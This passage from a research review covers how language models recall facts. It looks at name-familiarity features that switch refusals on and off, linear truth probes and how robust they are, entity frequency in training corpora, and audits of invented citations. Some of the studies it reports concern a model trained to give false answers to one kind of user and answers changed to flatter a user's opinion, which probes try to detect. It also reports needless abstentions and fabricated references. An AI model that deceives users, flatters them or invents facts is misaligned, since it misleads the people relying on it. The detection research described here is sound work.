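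The study is more informative about grammar and reasoning than about templates and slots. Its only tests of stored facts are two tasks about capital cities, which appear constantly in the training text, and these tasks formed their own cluster, separate from both groups. The study classifies "Roses are a type of flower" as word meaning, but it looks much like a fact. None of the tasks involves the layout of a reference or the order of a biography.

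### Features that signal a familiar name

Hanna and colleagues needed tasks the models could already do, since otherwise there might be no mechanism to find. Ferrando and colleagues studied why a model answers even when recall fails by looking for signs that it distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable idea. The researchers counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Across all four types of name, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. The clearest were in the middle layers. One feature for unknown names responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a made-up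 Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

These features affect whether a model declines to answer. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B about unknown names, and it declined some of the questions. When they boosted the unknown-name feature, it declined nearly all of them. Boosting the known-name feature made it decline slightly less often, and preventing the network from producing the unknown-name signal sharply reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

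The unknown-name feature also reduced later heads' attention to the name, including in the heads that extract attributes, so it interferes with recall as well as encouraging refusal. Ferrando and colleagues had found the features in the base model, so post-training seems to have connected refusals to a signal that pretraining had already produced.

### How recognition can switch off a refusal

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers described a more complete mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found "can't answer" features that are active by default whenever the model receives a question as an assistant. When Haiku is asked which sport the unknown "Michael Batkin" plays, features for unfamiliar names strengthen these default features, and it says it has no record of such a person. When it is asked about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names suppress the "can't answer" features, and it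 answers "Basketball". When the researchers activated the familiar-name features during the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport.

This explains one kind of fluent error. Haiku credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. The familiar-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline to answer. Haiku also declined to answer the same question about a less well-known researcher, without any intervention.

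Suppose a model's training data includes a good deal about Maren Holtby's work on mosses but not Holtby's birthday. When asked for the birthday, the model gives a plausible date because the familiar name switches off its refusal, whether or not the model has learned that particular fact. If this is right, models trained to decline should invent more about half-familiar people than about complete strangers.

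The Anthropic evidence is incomplete. The researchers had to push features well beyond their usual levels to get clear effects. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was also not enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question, so other components must contribute to that decision.

### How far other models work the same way

Many models recognize names, but refusing to answer is not as common. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested twelve models from four families on 1,200 real Polish names and 240 invented ones. In every family, a small classifier could tell real names from invented ones using the model's activity before it answered. For the largest model in each family, the classifier scored the real name higher in 86–93% of random pairs of one real and one invented name. Spelling explains some of this, since a classifier that saw only the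 letters reached 79%.

Of those four models, only Gemma 4 12B ever declined to answer, while Bielik 11B, PLLuM 12B and Qwen3 14B each gave 1,600 answers with no refusals. Gemma declined more than half of the questions about real people but only 3% of those about real cities, so its refusals depend on the type of subject as well as on familiarity.

Brzezinka then changed the familiarity signal in Gemma 4 12B. Lowering it raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Raising it cut refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model fluently made up biographies for them. Random changes of the same size produced no refusals and garbled the text. This is good evidence that the signal can control refusals, but the test used only 42 athletes in each group, and Brzezinka had derived the signal from the same names.

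Familiarity with a name is also a poor guide to whether a model can recall a particular fact about it, as the Karpathy example suggests. In Brzezinka's earlier study, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), the internal activity of Bielik models separated well-known names from obscure real ones almost perfectly but predicted much less well whether an answer would be correct.

It is less clear whether other models decline by default. A small replication on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, found no default refusal in a base model, which has had no training in declining. Boosting Jordan's features made "basketball" the top prediction for Michael Batkin, but the 4,697 features probably carried information about basketball as well as familiarity.

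Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, describe almost the reverse order in post-trained models. They studied ten models from five families and compared the scores of the most likely first token of an answer and the most likely first token of an abstention. On average, the answer token scored higher for 27% of the unanswerable questions. Components that promote an answer tended to act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstention acted mostly in the last fifth of the network and were often too weak to override them.

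Strengthening the abstention components up to threefold cut unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Unexpectedly, when the answer-promoting components were removed, the models switched to answering far more often than to abstaining. These components evidently help a model tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, rather than just pushing it to answer.

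This need not contradict the Haiku study. Nguyen and colleagues used questions that had no definite answer or lacked information, not questions about unfamiliar people, and they measured whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks instead of features. They also excluded wrong answers to answerable questions, such as the Karpathy error. But given their results, the Haiku finding that the model refuses by default and recognition switches the refusal off can't be assumed to hold for other models.

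How often models make up an answer also varies with the kind of fact requested. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four models about invented subjects, using 200 questions for each of 15 relations, such as a landmark's country or a company's chief executive. For some relations, a single linear formula, applied to the model's internal representation of the subject, closely approximates its representation of the answer. The better the formula worked for a relation, the more often the models made up an answer instead of declining, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84.

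The formula worked well for a landmark's country but less well for chief executives. One model placed the non-existent Tedoso Hall in the United States. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model declines less often when it can easily produce something of the right type, even if it knows nothing about the subject. Their evidence is correlational. Countries are also easier to guess than executives' names because there are fewer of them, and the statistical controls only partly address that concern.

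## Probing studies: whether a model's internal activity marks statements as true

The familiarity signals in Gemma and Claude respond to a name, regardless of what the model then writes about the person. Detecting a wrong birthplace would require a signal that depends on the whole claim and differs between "Maren Holtby was born in Leeds" and "Maren Holtby was born in Hull". Researchers look for such a signal by training truth probes on a model's internal activity.

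### How to train and score a probe

According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes to study what the layers of image networks represent. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell used probes to test whether a language model's internal activity marks statements as true.

Researchers start with labelled statements, usually half true and half false. They run each one through the model and record the activity of one layer at the last token, where the model can draw on the whole sentence. In Llama 3.1 8B this gives a list *h* of 4,096 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

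> *s* = *θ* · *h* + *b*

Let *y* be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Training chooses the weights *θ* and the constant *b* to minimize the average of log(1 + e^(−*ys*)) plus a penalty for large weights. True statements then tend to get high scores and false ones low scores. Training does not change the language model. Researchers call *θ* a truth direction, because a statement's score depends on how far the activity it produces in the model lies along *θ*.

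The usual measure of a probe's success is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC near 0 means the probe ranks almost every pair the wrong way round, which takes as much information as ranking them correctly.

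Some studies probe whether a statement in the prompt is true. Others probe whether the answer a model has just given is correct.

### What the early studies claimed

Between 2022 and 2024, several groups reported that the internal activity of language models cleanly separates true statements from false ones. Collin Burns and co-authors found a direction in this activity that tracks truth, without using labels. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on statements about some topics, such as cities and animals, and predicted the truth of statements about another topic. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark argued that a linear probe is enough to separate true statements from false ones and called the pattern a "geometry of truth". Kenneth Li and co-authors shifted a model's activity along such directions to make its answers more truthful. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States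 in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that correct and hallucinated answers are linearly separable in the middle and later layers of three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested Azaria and Mitchell's probes on negated sentences and found that accuracy fell by roughly 20%. A probe learns whatever separates the true statements from the false ones in its training examples, and that may be a feature that only correlates with truth in those examples. In response, Lennart Bürger and co-authors reported in 2024 that two directions in the model's internal activity, used together, could separate true from false statements whether or not the statements were negated.

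### Why pretraining might produce a truth signal

Pretraining never labels a statement as true, so it isn't obvious why a model would represent truth. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues suggest that false statements tend to appear together. A model that has read one false claim on a page can predict the next claim better by expecting it to be false too.

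They trained small transformers on pairs of facts that were either both right or both random. With 99% of pairs right, the models memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, and the truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500. The signal appeared late because it reduces the loss much less than memorising does. Learning a fact with 512 possible answers reduces the loss by about 9 bits. Once the model knows the facts, learning to detect the random pairs reduces it by only about 0.08 bits per pair, compared with a full bit if half the pairs were random.

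In these models, the signal comes from comparing the model's stored answer with the one in the text. "True" therefore means "what the training text usually says", so a popular misconception would count as true. If a birthday never appeared in training, the model would have no stored answer to compare with the text.

Ravfogel and colleagues present this as one possible mechanism, not as an account of how large models work. Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is also indirect. In a set of news articles, events labelled as definitely not having happened appeared together about twice as often as expected by chance, but an article can truthfully report that something did not happen. Llama 3 8B did behave as they expected, giving the right answer about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones.

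### Statements that look less like training text

If a model has stored a fact in a general form, its activity should differ between true and false versions of a sentence, however the sentence is written. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) on ten open models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used Azaria and Mitchell's simple statements and three sets of questions paired with right or wrong answers.

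They then altered the text by adding one to five typos or inserting stray punctuation as often as every five characters. They also rearranged sentences into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, as in "Much to learn, you still have". They negated statements, swapping the true and false labels to match, and machine-translated statements into French and Spanish.

To measure how far each version was from ordinary training text, the researchers used perplexity, which is e raised to the model's average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. They checked this measure on an OLMo model, whose training data is public. Versions with higher perplexity tended to contain phrases that were rarer in that data, with a correlation of −0.69 between perplexity and phrase frequency.

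On the simple statements in their original form, Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUC of at least 0.96 with all three methods. Two were probes, one linear and one a small neural network. In the third, P(True), the model is prompted to judge whether a statement is correct, and the score is the probability it assigns to "correct". With all three methods, the AUC fell as perplexity rose. The neural-network probe's AUC started between 0.75 and 0.98 on the four datasets and fell on every one, most steeply on exam questions from the MMLU benchmark.

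The decline was steepest in Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, and almost absent in Gemma 3 4B. The smallest Llama scored only 0.59 on the original statements, so its score had little room to fall, and Haller and colleagues left it out when they compared model sizes. Their slopes are best read as a ranking, because they are described as standardised but some are below −1, which is impossible for an ordinary standardised slope with one predictor.

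Haller and colleagues trained a new probe for each altered version, which makes their result stronger than most failures of this kind. Researchers more often train a probe on one kind of text and test it on another. In a typical example from *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a direction that separated honest from dishonest answers almost perfectly dropped to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrased questions. The model's activity might still have separated the two kinds of answer along a different direction. A probe trained on the altered text, such as sentences with typos, could have found that direction. If it still does worse than a probe trained on clean sentences, the information itself has become harder to extract.

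Unlike the old probes, the retrained probes did as well on negated statements as on the originals. This suggests that Levinstein and Herrmann had found a fault in the old probes rather than a gap in what the model represents.

Other factors may also explain part of the decline. Haller and colleagues chose the best layer using the original text and kept it for the altered text, so they may have missed a layer that handled typos better. A typo in a name can also remove the information that identifies the fact, so a human reader would struggle too. Translation lowered the AUC without measurably raising perplexity, so unfamiliar text cannot be the whole cause.

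Two further results count against a simple link between exposure and robust storage. The decline was about as steep for exam questions that the model normally answered correctly as for the full set. It was also no less steep for topics whose text looked more familiar to the model. The AUC for world history started high and fell sharply, perhaps because its questions are long.

### Changing the style of medical facts

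In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) studied changes in wording that are more natural than typos and stray punctuation. They took 500 medical exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite them in four styles: a textbook, a patient's question, a clinical note and casual internet English. They trained probes on the textbook style in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, then tested the probes on new facts in all four styles.

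The average AUC was 0.775 in the textbook style and about 0.095 lower in the other styles. Clinical notes, with their fragments and abbreviations, were the hardest for all four models. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the signal is largely robust to style. That is fair compared with the typo results, since their notes and casual texts had six to seven times the perplexity of the original questions. But the textbook AUC was only 0.275 above chance, so the change of style removed about a third of the probes' advantage. Training on all four styles recovered roughly two-thirds of the loss.

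Changing the exam reduced the probes' performance more than changing the style. The same probes lost 0.12 on medical questions from MMLU and 0.21 on an Indian entrance exam, where they scored between 0.52 and 0.60. Rewriting the Indian questions in the format of the first exam made no difference. Mishra and colleagues suspect that the drop occurs because each exam's writers construct wrong answers differently. A probe may partly learn what a typical wrong answer looks like in one exam, which is closer to form than to factual content.

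*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a more encouraging AUC of 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions, but this test was much easier because the rewording only added stock openings such as "To be precise" to unchanged answers.

### One truth direction or many

A general truth direction would let developers train a probe on easy facts and use it on claims they cannot check. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found no such direction. They trained probes on seven sets of questions to predict whether a model's own answers were correct. Most probes did poorly outside their own set, and arithmetic and biology were especially isolated. In Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Probes trained on six sets did not work well on the seventh.

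The exception was that probes trained on any one of three sets of general-knowledge questions also worked on the other two. This matters for names and dates because a single signal could still cover many kinds of fact, even though the result counts against one that covers both facts and arithmetic.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that a general truth direction can exist even when probes trained on one kind of statement fail on another. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics each worked on the other four kinds, but failed on answers that the model had changed to agree with a user's stated opinion. A single probe trained on all of these kinds of statement, including the changed answers, did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that a model has a range of truth directions, some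 general and some specific to one kind of claim.

The two teams' findings are closer than their titles suggest. Azizian and colleagues also trained one probe on all their sets at once, and it did only slightly worse than the separate probes. But adding the separate probes together worked about as well, which would be expected if each direction worked for its own task without interfering with the others. A joint probe can therefore succeed without finding a single shared signal, and Ying and colleagues accept that their general direction may be a sum of specific ones.

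They also question the use of cosine similarity. Their model's activity consists of 8,192 numbers, but nearly all the variation lies along fewer than 100 directions, and differences along the rest hardly affect a probe's scores. They therefore weight each direction by how much the activity varies along it. This weighted similarity equals the correlation between two probes' scores on the test statements. It predicted almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer (*R*² = 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary version). That is partly expected, because probes that give similar scores rank statements similarly. Still, the result means that a low ordinary cosine similarity is weak evidence that two kinds of truth are separate.

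Results also depend on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". In layers 4 to 10, the probes were almost perfect on similar sentences but had an AUC near 0 on negated ones such as "Paris is not in Australia", which they rated as false. At that depth the probe may be detecting whether the city and the country belong together, which gives the wrong answer whenever the sentence contains "not". By the middle layers, the probes handled both kinds of sentence. Poulis and colleagues think Bürger's team found two directions because it studied layer 12, which is partway through this change.

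Adding an instruction to the prompt also changed the directions. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, they found a direction almost unrelated to the one they found without the question.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes how a probe can fail even though the information is still present in the model. A model was trained to report a fact truthfully to one kind of user and falsely to another. A probe trained only on the truthful conversations scored close to 0 on the false answers, because it could not separate what was true from what the model should say when the two always matched in its training data. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1. However, the model's prompt stated the fact, so the probe may have detected a copy retained from the prompt rather than anything recalled from the weights.

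In each of these cases, a probe did much better when its training included the material it was tested on:

| Test material | AUC of a probe trained on other material | AUC when training included this material |
|---|---|---|
| Negated sentences about cities, early layers (Poulis and colleagues) | About 0 | Very high |
| Counting how many of five cities are in a country (Poulis and colleagues) | 0.57 | 0.82 |
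| Answers changed to agree with a user (Ying and colleagues) | About 0.55 | Above 0.95 |
| False answers to one kind of user (Jayabahu) | Near 0 | 1 |

Poor transfer is therefore weak evidence about what a model represents. Haller and colleagues avoided this problem by retraining their probes, but Jayabahu warns that after retraining, a change in AUC between two conditions may come from either the model's activity or the newly fitted probe. In one comparison, a new probe and an old one both passed every check on truthful conversations, then scored 0.08 and 0.99 on the same false answers. This risk is smaller for Haller and colleagues because they trained and tested each probe on the same kind of text. Still, part of the decline they reported could arise because probes are harder to fit on noisy sentences.

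### Internal activity tracks recall more than truth

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that probes mostly detect whether a model is using stored knowledge about a subject, which it can do and still be wrong. They had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual statements built from Wikidata, then divided the errors into two kinds.

In an **associated error**, the model relies on something it has stored about the subject. For example, it may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because the training text often mentions Obama and Chicago together. In an **unassociated error**, the answer has little to do with the subject. For example, a model that has stored nothing about a Brenda Johnston may say she was born in Portland, a plausible answer for almost any name.

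To tell associated errors from unassociated ones, Cheang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how far the probabilities of the next word shifted. They counted an error as associated if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

The mix varied with the subject's popularity, measured by monthly views of its Wikipedia page. In the least popular of three groups, 94% of answers were unassociated errors, 1% were associated errors and 5% were correct. In the most popular group, 34% were unassociated errors, 14% were associated errors and 52% were correct. Associated errors therefore made up about 1% of the mistakes about the least popular subjects and 29% of the mistakes about the most popular.

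Cheang and colleagues then trained separate classifiers to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The AUCs for Llama were:

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activity at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Activity at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probability the model gave its answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

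When the model made up an answer without using the subject's name (an unassociated error), its internal activity differed clearly from that of a correct answer. When it said Chicago instead of Honolulu, its activity looked much like that of a correct answer, and its confidence didn't help identify the error. Unassociated errors could be detected from the subject's popularity almost as well as with the probes, which supports the view that the probes were detecting recall.

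The two kinds of error are less distinct than their names suggest, because blocking attention affects answers to varying degrees. A cut-off at the average effect for correct answers must leave some correct answers below it. Some errors in the unassociated group probably involved a weak association, so a lower cut-off would reduce the 94% and 34%. The method also guarantees that associated errors resemble correct answers in their use of attention. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this and report similar results when they disturbed the activity at the name or at the last token instead.

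Their account is compatible with high AUCs on simple statements. In "Paris is in France", the usual association is also true, so a probe that detects associations will do well. Their account also need not conflict with the hidden answers that Gekhman and colleagues found. Gekhman and colleagues' probe compared several answers to the same question, whereas Cheang and colleagues' classifiers judged single answers to different questions. A probe could rank Honolulu above Chicago as Obama's birthplace even if the model's activity contained no general mark of falsehood.

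### What a probe can show about wording-bound facts and rewarded guesses

If a fact is bound to its wording, signs of it should weaken as the wording changes. Haller and colleagues' results fit this prediction, and the smaller losses in the medical study suggest that an ordinary change of style weakens these signs less than damaging the text does. But the prompt already contains the answer, so these probes measure recognition, and a high AUC does not show that the model could have supplied the fact itself. The model may still encode a fact when the AUC is low, because the signal may be in another layer or in a form the probe cannot detect.

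Cheang and colleagues' results suggest that a model's internal activity often shows doubt about obscure subjects. When they trained Llama to decline on 1,000 unassociated errors, it went on to decline 82% of new ones, but also 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new ones. Rewarding models for expressing doubt should therefore help most with obscure subjects and less with errors like Obama and Chicago, where the model's activity shows little doubt.

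Even a perfect probe would not prove that the model uses the information, because a probe can find a pattern among the thousands of numbers in a layer's activity that has no effect on the answer. When Ravfogel and colleagues shifted the activity of Llama 3 8B along its truth direction, correct answers became more likely, even after misleading sentences. But Jayabahu found that the direction that best revealed the truth had little effect on the answers of a model that had learned to give false ones.

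Ying and colleagues tested general and specific directions on factual questions in Llama 3.1 8B, comparing the probability of the right answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type. Most specific directions improved the odds of the right answer, by about 5% on average, while the general direction reduced them by about 7%. The effect was smallest where the model had initially given the wrong answer a higher probability. The specific directions strengthened the model's preference for right answers it already favoured, but rarely brought out right answers it had rated less likely.

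Ying and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training, using answers that the model had changed to agree with a user. Probes trained on other kinds of truth detected these answers with an AUC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Post-training had evidently made the models' internal representation of this kind of falsehood less similar to that of other kinds. Inventing a fact about an obscure person, such as a birthday, is a different kind of error, and none of these teams made the comparison for it.

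## Corpus and field studies: rare names, rare facts and invented references

Cheang and colleagues used a subject's popularity to help detect Llama's made-up answers. Popularity is a proxy for entity frequency, which is how often a person, place, work or other named thing appears in the training text. Most studies of rare subjects rely on some proxy like this because few developers publish their training text.

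### How to count a name

The most direct method is to count mentions in an open training corpus. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) searched Dolma, an 11-terabyte corpus used to train the OLMo models, for every known name of each entity and added up the matches. It takes less work to look up how many views the subject's Wikipedia page gets each month. Other researchers count links in knowledge bases such as Wikidata or DBpedia, which store facts as connections between entities.

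These measures can be only weakly correlated. He et al. compared their Dolma counts with Wikidata counts, both on a logarithmic scale, and found a correlation of 0.29, which means that one measure accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other. A study that sorts subjects by their Wikidata links may therefore put many of them in the wrong group.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from errors in the corpus counts. "Buffalo" can mean a city, a football team or an animal, and a plain text search counts all three. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, had a language model check the passages that such searches returned. When the search ignored capital letters and included alternative names, as few as 27% of the passages were about the right entity.

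Counts from different corpora agree much better with each other. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, compared five corpora, including Wikipedia, and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between their counts. They counted the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. This count is closer to the frequency of the fact than a count of either name alone. Among questions with fewer than five such documents, the number of documents mentioning only the subject, or only the answer, no longer predicted whether a model would answer correctly.

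Even this count is rough. Kandpal and colleagues read one matching document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, while another 27% contained something relevant.

### The first results

Kandpal and colleagues tested models on TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. The 176-billion-parameter BLOOM model answered about 25% correctly when around ten training documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and more than 55% when 10,000 did. Accuracy rose slowly with model size. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the BLOOM family and estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts.

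That forecast now looks too pessimistic. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had encoded nearly all the facts they tested from Wikipedia's least-visited pages and could directly recall most of them. However, the two tests used different questions, and a fact from a little-read Wikipedia page may still appear on many copies of that page.

Mallen and colleagues (2022) introduced PopQA, a widely used set of 14,000 questions, in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They turned facts from Wikidata into questions, using a template for each of 16 relations, and measured each subject's popularity by page views. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and a much larger version of GPT-3 scored 19%. Nearly all the benefit of size was on popular subjects.

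Accuracy also depended on the kind of fact. Models did well on questions about a subject's country, even when the subject was obscure, because they could often guess the country from the name. On questions about a film's director, accuracy rose steadily with the film's popularity. Frequency therefore matters most when the name and the template do little to narrow down the answer, which is also when the singleton bound applies best.

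Mallen and colleagues then added a Wikipedia paragraph to each prompt. With this help, a model with 2.7 billion parameters beat unaided GPT-3 on questions about the least popular subjects. For popular subjects, the added paragraph sometimes misled a large model that would otherwise have answered correctly.

### Are questions about rare subjects simply harder?

Kandpal and colleagues checked this against people's answers to another set of questions. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where models did worst. But they could read a Wikipedia page while answering, so the comparison shows that the answers were easy to look up, not that they were easy to recall.

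In *COMPARISONQA*, Zong, Wang and colleagues (2024) controlled for difficulty by asking the same question about two entities of the same type, such as two universities, one with many links in DBpedia and one with few. They generated 283,455 such pairs, each with four possible answers. GPT-4o answered 93.9% correctly for the well-connected entities and 85.8% for the less-connected ones. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 85.6% and 73.9%.

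A language model wrote the questions, but three experts judged 95.5% of a sample of 200 pairs sound. Link counts are also a poor guide to what the training text contains. Relying on them probably made the measured gap smaller, because sorting entities into the wrong groups makes the groups more alike.

### The same fact with the names reversed

If A is married to B, then B is married to A. A study by He and colleagues used four such symmetric relations to test whether a model recognises a fact equally well in both directions. They asked OLMo 2 32B questions such as "Is A married to B?", trying up to 36 combinations of the entities' alternative names, and counted a fact as recognised if the model answered "yes" for any combination.

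The table gives the percentage of facts recognised. The frequent names appeared at least 100,000 times in Dolma, and the rare ones fewer than 1,000 times.

| Relation | Frequent name first | Rare name first | Both names frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 70.9 | 45.0 | 67 |
| Sibling | 78.6 | 67.5 | 78 |
| Twin town | 17.6 | 11.0 | 23 |
| Shared border | 14.7 | 14.1 | 67–68 |

In one example, a smaller OLMo model agreed that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona but not that Raul has a sibling named Diego. When both names were frequent, the order made no significant difference. He and colleagues suggest that well-known names usually come first in ordinary sentences, so the training text mostly states such facts in one direction. This fits the wording-bound explanation and the results Calderon and colleagues got with reversed questions.

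The test used only true statements, so a model that is more likely to answer "yes" when a sentence begins with a famous name would produce the same pattern even if it had learned nothing about the marriage. The tendency to answer "yes" clearly varied between models. For twin towns with the frequent name first, Llama 3.1 8B answered "yes" to 89% of the pairs and OLMo 2 13B to 3%, a gap too large to come from differences in factual knowledge alone. Including false statements about marriages in the test would have shown how much of the effect comes from the tendency to answer "yes".

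### Linking facts to the passages a model has read

Gottesman and colleagues built LMEnt to trace what a model learns back to its training text. They marked about 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities in the English Wikipedia, then trained 12 models of up to a billion parameters on it. They identified the mentions using links that Wikipedia's editors had added, a program that matches names to Wikidata entries, and another that works out what expressions such as "the team" refer to. For any fact, a researcher can find the passages that mention both its subject and its answer, and the training step that used each one.

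The number of these shared passages was a better predictor of accuracy on PopQA than page views or mentions of the subject or the answer alone. The models answered 66% of questions correctly when the subject and answer often appeared together, but only 7.4% overall, because PopQA consists mostly of rare facts. As in the earlier studies, larger models did better on frequent facts but hardly any better on rare ones.

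Frequency did not fully determine what the models learned. Gottesman and colleagues tested the billion-parameter model every 20,000 training steps. It learned 8% of the facts in the rarest group (1 to 10 shared passages) and forgot 5.2% of those in the most frequent group (more than 1,000). Some of this forgetting is expected, since a model can forget only what it has learned.

How a passage refers to an entity may also matter. Among the most frequent facts, those the model got right had a higher share of passages that named both entities outright, instead of using a pronoun or a description such as "the 47th president". Gottesman and colleagues did not rewrite any passages to test whether this was the cause. Their models are also small and were trained only on Wikipedia, so the results may not hold for models trained on the wider web.

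### Experiments that change the training text

These comparisons are correlational. Facts that appear often may differ from rare ones in other ways, for example by being easier to guess from related facts. To test for a causal effect, Kandpal and colleagues chose 100 TriviaQA questions at each level of frequency and deleted every training document that mentioned both the subject and the answer of any of these questions. This removed about 30% of the corpus. They then trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the rest and compared it with one trained on the full corpus.

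Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It changed little on questions that had few, which neither model could answer well. The second model also had 30% less training, which could explain part of the fall, though Kandpal and colleagues describe the overall loss of performance as slight. They looked only at questions whose documents they had deleted, so they had no untouched questions to show the effect of the shorter training alone.

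Zucchet and colleagues had finer control because they chose how often each of their invented people appeared. Their model learned more slowly about the rare ones. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that repetition improves recall, although both used models much smaller than current ones.

### Invented references

References are the best field case for comparing form with factual content, because their form is almost fixed and anyone can check whether the cited work exists. We can also use them to test the frequency account on facts that rarely appear only once in the training data.

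In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) reports that William Walters and Esther Wilder asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short literature reviews in 2023 and checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. In 2025, Jake Linardon and co-authors found that GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28–29% on less familiar disorders.

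Naser tested ten models without web search on topics from four fields and collected 69,557 references. A program looked up each one in three scholarly databases and scored the best match from 0 to 100, with 60% of the score for the title and 20% each for the authors and the year. Naser counted a reference as invented if it scored below 80. The rates ran from 11.4% to 56.8%, but they depend heavily on that cut-off:

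| Model | Invented, cut-off at 80 | Invented, cut-off at 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |
| All ten models | 42% | 17% |

The lower cut-off is probably more accurate about which works exist. Naser had another model search the web for a sample of the references, and it found that 71 of the 75 that had scored between 65 and 79 were real, as were 8 of the 75 in the sample classed as invented. More than half of the references counted as invented under the strict rule were therefore real works with some details wrong. In the Holtby example, this would mean citing the real article on upland moss with a few words of the title changed or the wrong year.

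Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science. They checked only the titles, against a bibliographic database, Google Scholar and web search results, and allowed a difference of about one or two words. DeepSeek V3.1 invented the smallest share of its references (14%) and Hunyuan A13B the largest (95%). In a manual check, all 400 sampled references that had passed were real, and 392 of the 400 that had failed were correctly classified.

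The rates seem to depend on the request as well as the model. Llama 4 Maverick invented 46% of its references in this study, compared with 12% or 34% in Naser's, depending on the cut-off. Xu and colleagues asked for 10, 20 or 30 references per request, so a model that can produce only six real ones must either return too few or invent the rest. They describe their figures as a controlled baseline, not an estimate of what users encounter.

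Both audits found fewer invented references in fields with a large presence online. By Naser's strict rule, the rate was 27% in language processing and AI and 50% in structural engineering. This fits the frequency account, but neither study counted how often the papers appeared in any training corpus.

### Recent papers and famous papers

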